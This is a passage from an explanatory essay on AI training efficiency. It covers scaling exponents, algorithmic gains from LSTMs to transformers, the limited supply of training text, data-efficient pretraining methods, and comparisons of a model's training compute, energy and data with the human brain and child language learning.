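The data exponent is a third of this sum. Adam's measured values add up to 1.04, close to the prediction. An optimizer that builds confidence faster therefore makes slower progress on direction. Better learning-rate schedules lowered the loss by 30 to 60 percent but did not change the exponent either, as long as the peak rate stayed within a realistic range. Lee and colleagues see one possible way to exceed 1/3, which is to use data with fewer examples close to the boundary between two answers.

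The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Ramani and Jain varied the number of parameters in a model without a softmax, while Lee's team varied the data in a model with one. Language models have a softmax, but they also learn in every layer, so neither experiment closely matches training a language model.

### From LSTMs to transformers

An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team, which includes Neil Thompson, who worked on the 2020 cost forecasts, ran experiments on language models to find out which improvements were responsible.

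They first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they undid one improvement and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each block of calculation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a version of Adam, instead of SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
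| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler form of normalization (RMSNorm) | 1.09-fold |
| Different learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05-fold |

Multiplying such savings exaggerates their combined effect. By that method, undoing four improvements made since 2017 should have raised the cost 3.55-fold, but the actual increase was only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare undoing an improvement to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in a real Model T because the other parts do not suit it, so the test overstates the modern engine's importance.

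Moving from the best designs before 2017 to a modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold at this size. Including generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenization and mixture of experts brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

The team then asked whether some improvements save more at larger scales. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language before transformers. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can access earlier tokens directly. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on web text.

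| Design | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent substantially, but the later improvements together barely changed it. A comparison of SGD with AdamW in transformers also found little difference in the exponent. That comparison is better evidence about optimizers in language models than either of the 2026 studies, though the SGD runs were less stable.

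Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the advantage is 352-fold for a transformer built by the Kaplan team's rules. Chinchilla's better division of compute between parameters and text multiplies this by 3.7. That gain also depends on scale, though it doesn't change the exponent. Improvements that help equally at every scale contribute another factor of 2.6. Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

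Since these savings multiply, the team compares their logarithms. By that measure, 88 percent of the gains it could account for depended on scale, and the switch to transformers alone made up 72 percent.

These shares depend on extending the curves by a factor of about 65,000, because the largest transformer the team trained used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual estimate. If the gap between the exponents were 25 percent smaller, the total gain would be 485-fold instead of 3,360-fold, and if it were 25 percent larger, the gain would be about 36,000-fold. In both cases, the scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain.

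Both exponents are also far below 1/6. Gundlach's team point out that exponents differ between studies that use different text and tokenizers. Another explanation, from Liu and Gore's theory, is that such small models had not yet reached the stage where the softmax controls progress. If so, LSTMs and transformers might have the same exponent at larger scales.

The comparison may also have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. Gradient descent adjusted them over stretches of only 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the transformers, and in Cagnetta's theory a learner that makes poor use of distant tokens falls behind as data grows. Few researchers have worked out how to tune LSTMs at different sizes, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But Kaplan's team found in 2020 that transformers gained more than LSTMs from additional parameters, and a 2021 study found steeper scaling for transformers in modeling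 speech. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain all three results.

### Deepening a network during training

A more recent experiment found that the exponent changed in larger models. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that became deeper partway through training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, so the researchers expected extra layers to be most useful toward the end of training.

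They tuned the training recipe separately for each design, because a poor recipe can make the exponent look worse than it is. At 10^20 FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the growing one to reach the same loss, and 1.36 times as much as a growing one whose added layers reused existing parameters. A simpler change, normalizing the data between blocks of layers and adding an earlier result back in, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 without any growth. All three advantages increased with scale. Reusing parameters without growth did not improve the exponent.

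The team tested the prediction by training a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters on eight times more compute than any run used to fit the curve, and its loss fell on the curve. Its advantage over a standard transformer was 1.8-fold. It also matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks, using about a twentieth of the compute, but most of that saving must come from other improvements since 2020.

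Chen and colleagues project that the advantage would reach 2.7-fold at 10^25 FLOP. That growth implies only a slightly better exponent. If a standard transformer needs 64 times as much compute to halve its reducible loss, a growing network would need about 53 times as much. But Liu and Gore predicted that reusing layers in this way would not change the exponents. Either their theory has an exception, or the growing networks' advantage will stop increasing at some larger scale.

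A design's scaling exponent may depend on how well the design suits its data. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), a survey of such results, describes experiments on artificial languages with a nested structure, like phrases inside sentences. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of parameters to each group of neighboring items, improved faster with scale than transformers did because their structure matched that of the languages. Transformers do better than LSTMs on real text, so no single ranking of designs holds for all data.

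These results count against the idea that text alone determines the exponent. But the clearest change of exponent in language models, from LSTMs to transformers, was measured in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the gain from deepening networks during training is small. Most other changes researchers have tested in language models moved only the coefficient. This evidence therefore does not rule out a learner with a much flatter cost curve, but ordinary improvements to transformers have not come close to producing one.

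## Whether machines must learn from so much data

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. Halving the text term in the scaling law takes about eight times as many tokens, so halving it twice, starting from the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3, would take nearly a quadrillion. How serious this limit is depends on how much text exists and how much a model can learn from each page.

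### How much text there is

The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). It estimates that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on each. Assuming roughly four bytes per token and allowing for the uncertainty in every number, it gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

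Much of this text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of it without making their models worse. But developers can train on the good part more than once, so the forecast multiplies the stock by three to five. These two adjustments roughly cancel. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised forecast, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

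Training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, ten trillion tokens become about 330 trillion in four years, close to the whole stock. The full projection, which also uses forecasts of compute, gives a median date of 2028 for datasets to reach the whole stock, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. The date is earlier if developers train smaller networks on more text to make them cheaper to run. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the median date is 2027, and with 100 times it is 2025.

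The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The revision postponed that date by four years because researchers had since found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text a few times did little harm.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still cites the range of 2026 to 2032, though it notes that some leading researchers believe the good text has already run out. The slower growth of training runs since 2024 points to a later date. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the stock is enough for a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. If compute per run grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, it would take more than three years to reach that size. But the supply of new human text may be growing more slowly than the web. Stanford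 HAI cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

Developers could also train on private messages and closed social networks. This would raise the raw total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and they call it a grave violation of users' privacy. They also calculate that 10 million people writing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, even ten times as much text lasts only about two and a half years longer. Learning more from each token would help more, if developers can find a way to keep increasing how much models learn.

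### 200 million tokens and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) simulated a future with plenty of compute but little text. They gave every model the same 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 2,000 novels, and tried to get the loss as low as possible, however much compute it took.

The obvious approach, training a bigger network and showing it the text many times, helps at first, but then the network overfits, memorizing particular sentences instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was 3.75.

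Weight decay is a standard remedy for overfitting. At every step, the training program shrinks all the parameters slightly toward zero, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text repeatedly increases it. This makes it harder for the network to memorize one odd sentence, but it can still learn common patterns. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their largest networks needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. The loss then fell steadily as network size increased, and the fitted curve approached a limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large network.

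With strong weight decay, Kim's team saw no point, up to 1.4 billion parameters, at which making the network larger gave worse results on the same data. This qualifies Bryant and Liu's claim that a fixed dataset has a best network size.

The next step was to train an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. The networks learn from the same text, but each starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order. Each learns somewhat different patterns, so averaging cancels some of their mistakes. Three networks of 300 million parameters each did better together than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. The networks in a large ensemble worked best with weaker weight decay and more passes over the text than a single network did, probably because averaging removes some of the harm from overfitting.

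The table shows how much more text the ordinary recipe would need to match each improvement.

| Recipe | Data saving | How the team got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One network of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09-fold | Trained it |
| One infinitely large network, strong weight decay | 2.29-fold | Extended a curve |
| Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75-fold | Trained them |
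| Infinitely many, infinitely large networks | 5.17-fold | Extended several curves |

The headline figure of 5.17 is therefore an estimated limit, and the best measured result was 3.75. But the ordinary recipe in this comparison already repeats the text as often as is useful, so the saving is in addition to the allowance for repetition in the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues.

Running an ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much computation as running one. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by distillation. They had eight networks of 300 million parameters each generate text, then trained a new network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best network of that size without distillation, keeping 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit. Surprisingly, a network that learned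 from just one other network of its own size outperformed its teacher.

The team also tried these methods on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained further on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.6% |
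| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated text | 35.8% |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.2% |

Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold reduction in data. That estimate is generous because it compares eight carefully tuned models with one run on default settings. About half of the improvement came from tuning a single model, and similar tuning would probably have raised the 73-billion-token run's score too.

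### The slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the same problem into a public contest. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss wins. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter networks, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched ordinary training on a billion tokens while using a tenth of the data.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, then found a way to build an ensemble with less computation. Their program repeatedly raises and lowers the size of the parameter adjustments during one training run and saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. Large adjustments move the network toward a different solution, and small ones let it settle there. After the first few cycles, each copy also learns from the predictions of the copy before it. Finally, the program uses a little held-out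 text to set each copy's weight in the ensemble.

| Method | Passes over the text | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks trained separately | 256 | 3.048 | about 10-fold |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12-fold |
| q0 | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9-fold |

The method matched the eight separate networks after only about 56 passes. But returns diminished quickly, and in the last row nearly four times as many passes raised the saving by less than a tenth.

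Even the best of these systems is weak. It scored 49 percent on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science (unrelated to the ARC puzzles) on which guessing gives about 25 percent. Yet its 100 million training tokens are roughly as much language as a person may learn from.

### Whether the savings last at larger scale

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the saving stayed at around fivefold. The loss fell with the amount of text at nearly the same rate under every recipe, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, so the better recipes improved the coefficient but barely changed the exponent. Halving the reducible loss would still take 18 to 20 times as much text.

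If that pattern holds, a fivefold saving is useful at any scale, but it postpones the shortage by less than two years when datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. It is far from certain that the pattern holds, because the usable stock of 300 trillion tokens is nearly 200,000 times larger than the largest dataset in these experiments.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reach a gloomier conclusion about reusing text. They add reused tokens to the standard scaling law:

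L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

Here D is the number of new tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of a reused token relative to a new one. If η is 0.5, then 100 billion reused tokens count as 50 billion new ones. As reuse increases, η falls, so the total benefit approaches a limit however long training continues.

Qin and colleagues found that the most a network can gain from repeated text falls as the network grows. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted numbers imply that unlimited repetition is worth about four times the original text for a network of 600 million parameters, 1.5 times for one of 7 billion, and only 0.6 times for one of Chinchilla's size. An older rule of thumb held that the first four passes are almost as good as new text. By their fitted law, that rule would be right for networks of about 3 billion parameters but too optimistic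 for much larger ones.

The largest network in the fit had 600 million parameters, so the figure for a network of Chinchilla's size is an extrapolation by a factor of more than 100, and small errors in the exponents would change it a lot. The fitted law also describes single networks, while a good part of Kim's saving came from ensembles. I would not call the two results contradictory until someone has trained ensembles of much larger networks.

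*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) also finds that scarce text hurts large networks more, but it reports a technique that helps them more too. The network trains on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorized details. The technique lowered loss by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The paper estimates that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. The second copy adds compute to every training step.

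Their comparison with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, gives a reason to be cautious about claims for new methods. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 on scarce text and an ordinary model had 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from poor settings for the ordinary model.

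### Text that models write

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But errors and omissions can build up when models train on such text. If a phrase occurs on average once in a million tokens, a sample of a million tokens will lack it about 37 percent of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot pass the phrase on. When each model learns only from the one before, rare material disappears and the text becomes increasingly uniform, which researchers call model collapse.

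Keeping human text in the mixture can prevent collapse, as it did in Kim's distillation experiments. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites to the originals improved data efficiency 1.48-fold, and the benefit leveled off at about 32 versions. Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the improvement to 1.64-fold. Inserting model-written explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80-fold.

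However, the rewriting model had learned from about 75,000 times as many tokens as the small network was allowed. Some of the reduction in data may come from knowledge the rewriting model passed on. The team argues that this is not the whole explanation, but a frontier developer has no model trained on more data to use as a rewriter. Qin's law also predicts that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters, at least with the small rewriting model in that study.

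Another idea is to begin training on artificial patterns that contain no language, such as long strings of correctly matched brackets. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that this never beat ordinary text when both got the same compute. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, training on it again worked better than training on the patterns. When the artificial stage got extra compute, it helped with 50 and 100 million tokens of real text, but not with a billion. The networks also forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they moved on to language.

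Stanford HAI still finds no definitive evidence that model-written text can make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Mixing the two sometimes speeds up training five- to tenfold, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text. The evidence is stronger for later stages of training.

### Answers that a computer can check

Model-written data works best where a program can reject wrong answers. In mathematics, programming and games, a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. The program's checks supply information that was not in the training text, so the model can go beyond its human examples, as AlphaProof did with formal proofs. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers is also central to training reasoning models.

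This method does not extend easily to history, legal advice or good prose, where no program can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. It also uses a lot of compute for each piece of information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, though the attempt it judges may run to thousands of tokens. Ordinary text gives the network something to learn from at every token. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 attempts on average to succeed the first time. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from the verdicts, so the method depends on pretraining to make the model fairly competent first.

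### Compute in exchange for text

The slowrun allows a rough estimate of how much extra compute it takes to learn from less data. q0 makes 256 passes over 100 million tokens, so it processes 25.6 billion tokens in training. Ordinary training would need about 1.2 billion new tokens to reach the same loss, so q0 processes about 21 times as many. It also sends each token through 10 of the network's 30 layers five times, so every pass takes about 2.3 times as much compute. If the ordinary run used a network of the same size and made one pass over its data, q0 would use about 50 times as much compute to learn from a twelfth of the data. Running the finished ensemble also takes extra compute, unless someone distills it into a single network, which Mandal and colleagues did not try.

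Using more compute to make up for scarce text can still be worthwhile. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Bryant and Liu's formula can also divide a budget between text and compute, and as text becomes more expensive, the best split shifts toward smaller datasets and more passes over them. But a developer who makes this trade has less compute left for a larger network, so the shortage of text raises the bill for chips and power.

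Changes to the training recipe have cut the amount of text needed to reach a given loss severalfold. In that sense, the shortage is a limit on one way of using text, in which a single network is trained on web text for one or a few passes. Any method would still need some data, since no learner can know the date of an obscure battle without reading it somewhere or working it out from something else. But a better learner could pick up grammar, arithmetic and reasoning from far fewer examples. So far, the largest savings have come from models too weak to be useful, and nobody has shown that the same methods can produce a leading model from a small fraction of the usual text.

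## What brains show about the cost of intelligence

A person becomes generally intelligent on perhaps a hundred million words, a tiny fraction of the text a leading model is trained on, and with a brain that draws about 20 watts. Intelligence itself therefore cannot require as much data and power as today's training runs use. Toby Ord made this argument from existence in Forethought's essay on scaling. How much it implies about machines depends on the size of the gap, and on whether people and models do the same job from the same starting point.

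### How much a brain computes

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a human brain can do. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software.

Carlsmith's main method counts signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. A neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and each firing sends a signal through its synapses, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals arrive every second. A simple model of one signal's effect takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, with 10^15 in the middle. He thinks learning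 probably fits within the same range, and that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals add little because most are slower, rarer or less precise.

Carlsmith checked this against parts of the brain whose function computers can partly reproduce, and the results varied widely. An old estimate for the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, implies 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second when scaled up to the whole brain. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's signals imply 10^16 to 10^20. Landauer's limit gives a rough upper bound, since a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith puts the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP per second at less than 10 percent.

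Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of that total, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, or 20 times the total. Grok 4, the largest known training run, took 500 times as much computation as the brain. With Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, that ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 50,000. If a brain needed 10^21 FLOP per second, its first thirty years would take 2,000 times as much computation as training Grok 4.

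### Five megawatt-hours

The energy figure is much more certain. A brain using twenty watts for thirty years consumes about 5 megawatt-hours, which would cost roughly $500 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Including the rest of the body, which the brain needs, would only multiply the figure by about five.

Training Llama 3.1 405B on Meta's 27-megawatt cluster would have taken about 72 days at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed and used about 47,000 megawatt-hours, or 9,000 times what a brain uses in thirty years. Grok 4 took more than 12 times as much compute, so even on chips twice as efficient, it would have used as much energy as more than 50,000 brains do in that time.

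Most of this gap comes from hardware rather than from how models learn. On Carlsmith's central estimate, Llama's training took about 40 times as much arithmetic as thirty years of thinking, and each operation used more than 200 times as much energy. A better learning method could reduce the amount of arithmetic, but reducing the energy per operation would take better hardware.

### Words heard and tokens read

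Children hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total at about 100 million by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. At that source's rate of 1.3 tokens per word, the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 are about 11.5 trillion words.

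| | One person | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^24 FLOP in 30 years | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 40 |
| Energy | 5 MWh in 30 years | 47,000 MWh | 9,000 |
| Language | 100 million words by age 13 | 11.5 trillion words | 115,000 |

The largest gap is in data, partly because Llama covers more subjects and languages than a child does. It can answer questions about medicine and tax law in several languages, which no 13-year-old can do. A fairer test is to give a model as much language as a child gets and see whether it learns what the child learns.

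### Models on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge has run this test every year since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

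Learning grammar takes surprisingly little text. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, reviewed the BabyLM results and found a best score of 81 percent with 10 million words and 86 percent with 100 million, against roughly 90 percent for an individual person. *Reading Without a Reader* reports 80.5 percent for one of the Pythia models after about 230 billion words. The BabyLM model trained on 100 million words had some advantages, since it could use the words on both sides of a gap and train on the same text many times, but it did better with less than a two-thousandth of the data.

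The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent on a test of such constructions, and was barely better than chance at forming questions. Increasing the training data to 50 million words did not help with questions. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

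Knowledge of the world is weaker still. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP but fell short of people on tests of language understanding. The organizers also tried asking the models to perform new tasks from instructions alone, but gave up because training on so little data does not reliably produce that ability. They cite evidence that the necessary mechanism appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children can learn a game from an explanation long before they have heard that much language.

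The 2026 results show the same pattern. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, reproduce the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track as of September 8. Their own entry, developed by an automated AI research system, ranked first with an overall score of 42.25, an average of nine quite different measures. Across the ten entries they list, scores ranged from 67 to 73 percent on BLiMP and from 36 to 41 percent on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the best score in the 100-million-word track on a test of basic world knowledge was 59.5 percent, where guessing gives 50.

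These grammar scores are lower than the earlier record of 81 percent, but since 2025 the rules have limited entrants to about ten passes over their text. The organizers considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. The ranking also rewards things besides grammar, such as learning words in the order that children do.

Most entrants use text that somebody chose for the purpose. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, instead trained models on what 20 families said around their young children, recorded by cameras the children wore. A small GPT-2 model trained on all the families' speech, about 2.8 million tokens, scored 67 percent on a simple grammar test and 50 percent, which is chance, on world knowledge. The result does not show much about how much a child could learn from the same home, because, as *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language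 Models* (2026) points out, such recordings contain only a sample of what the children hear and experience.

### Children speed up

Frank's study gives a more precise account of the difference. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say at various ages, in English, Norwegian and Japanese, and fitted a model in which

odds that a child says a given word ∝ (age)^κ

If each word a child hears counts equally, κ is 1, and the odds that the child says a given word double when the child's age doubles. Frank's estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. Suppose the odds for some word are 1 to 1,000 at 12 months. At 24 months, they would be 1 to 500 if κ were 1, but about 1.5 to 1 if κ were 10.6, which means most children would say the word. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

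Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly the models learned each word. The models' κ was about 1. Each doubling of the data cut their remaining error by the same share, as a scaling law predicts, while the children's error fell by a growing share.

This is evidence that a steep data curve comes at least partly from the learner, since the models were given the kind of speech children hear and didn't speed up. It doesn't prove that children have a better learning rule, because their memory and hearing mature over the same years, they get better at pronouncing words, and they can use words they know to work out new ones. The data also stop at age three, so they don't show whether the acceleration continues through adult life.

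### What evolution had already done

The most serious objection is that evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. Evolution may have done most of the resource-intensive searching before any child was born, in which case thirty years of learning is only the last stage of training and the one that needs the fewest resources.

Ajeya Cotra estimated this in a 2020 forecast of when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several "biological anchors", which are estimates, based on brains or evolution, of the compute needed to train such an AI. According to Epoch AI's summary, her evolution anchor assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time since the first neurons appeared, and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. The total is about 10^41 FLOP. Over a billion years, that is a few thousand FLOP per second for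 each animal, which is plausible for a worm with 302 neurons.

That is 200 trillion times the compute of Grok 4. If every intelligent system needed a search of this size, nobody could afford to build one. But Cotra gave the anchor only 10 percent weight in her forecast, and there are good reasons to expect a designed search to need far less compute. Nearly all of those calculations went into worms finding food. Evolution also uses little information about each animal beyond whether it reproduced, whereas gradient descent calculates an adjustment to every parameter after every batch of text.

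Cotra's other anchors show how much the estimated training computation depends on the learning method. One is based on the computation a single brain performs from birth to age 32. Its median was about 10^28 FLOP, well above the 10^24 from simple multiplication, partly because engineered devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors based on a model that computes about as fast as a brain but needs as much training data as the neural networks of 2020. Their central estimates run from 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP, and nearly all of the difference from 10^24 comes from the extra data.

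A lifetime of learning corresponds to one training run, while evolution corresponds to the decades of research that produced the training method. Developers don't count that research toward the compute of Grok 4, so it would be inconsistent to count all of evolution toward the compute of a person.

### How much fits in a genome

Whatever evolution found has to reach the next generation through the genome, which is small. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) puts the genome's capacity at about 10^9 bits and estimates that listing every connection in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits. Even Llama-3 8B, a small language model, takes up more than 100 times as much space as the genome if each parameter has 16 bits. A child therefore cannot inherit anything like a trained language model's store of detailed knowledge.

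In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) accepts that the genome cannot list the brain's wiring, but he thinks most animal behavior is innate and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. This complicates the argument from existence. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own. On his account, the genome contains rules for wiring a brain, and those rules provide a framework for learning. For example, human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn whose faces they are.

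Shuvaev, Zador and their colleagues tested whether a short code can hold a complicated skill. They trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, along with a second network, the "genome", of about 2,000 parameters that generates the first one's connections. A network built from this genome recognized 94 percent of digits before any training of its own, compared with 98 percent for a fully trained one. With 1,000-fold compression, accuracy was 79 percent. A genome that specified the whole cortex would need about millionfold compression, far more than these experiments achieved.

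In these experiments, inherited structure saved some training but didn't make the networks learn more efficiently. The compressed networks for recognizing photographs started from a higher score, then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that score by ordinary training. The digit network's "genome" was a slight handicap when the task changed to recognizing clothes.

The small size of the genome is good evidence against the idea that people inherit most of what they know, but weaker evidence against the idea that they inherit an excellent way of learning, because a learning procedure can be short and still be very hard to find. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished model, yet it took researchers decades to develop. But people can learn algebra and programming from a few textbooks and some practice, and both are far too recent for evolution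 to have prepared anyone specifically for them. Whatever people inherit must therefore be fairly general, which is encouraging for anyone looking for a better learning method.

### Sight, touch and conversation

Counting words also leaves out most of what a child takes in. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each fiber carried just one bit a second, two eyes open for 12 hours a day would deliver about 3 × 10^13 bits a year. Llama 3's training text contains at most about 2 × 10^14 bits, so a child would match it in around seven years. Much of this visual input is repetitive, because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also become intelligent adults, so visual input can't be essential to intelligence.

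BabyLM has tested whether extra kinds of input help, with disappointing results. In 2024, no entry in the track for text with images beat the organizers' baseline models, and neither did the only entry in 2025. The organizers suspect that the form in which they supplied the images was partly to blame. Models that could practice with a larger model and receive feedback generally did worse than models trained only on text. These results show that current methods make poor use of pictures and conversation at this scale, but they don't measure how much children gain from them.

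Comparing children with language models by word count favors the models in one respect. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) notes that children learn from continuous speech and have to work out where one word ends and the next begins. Most BabyLM models get text with spaces between the words.

### One training run, many copies

A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Nobody can copy a brain, so every person has to learn to read from the beginning. Divided among 10 million users, the 47,000 megawatt-hours used to train Llama come to less than 5 kilowatt-hours each, about a thousandth of what one brain uses in thirty years. Training can therefore be extremely inefficient by biological standards and still use little energy per user.

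The brain's enormous advantage in learning does not necessarily mean it uses less energy to produce each word. A model with 405 billion parameters does about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for every token it produces. At the efficiency of its training run, that takes about 3.4 joules per token, or 4.4 joules per word. The brain of a person typing 40 words a minute uses about 30 joules per word. The model loses this advantage if it reasons through thousands of tokens before giving a short answer, and serving customers is often less efficient than training.

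### The right kind of hardware

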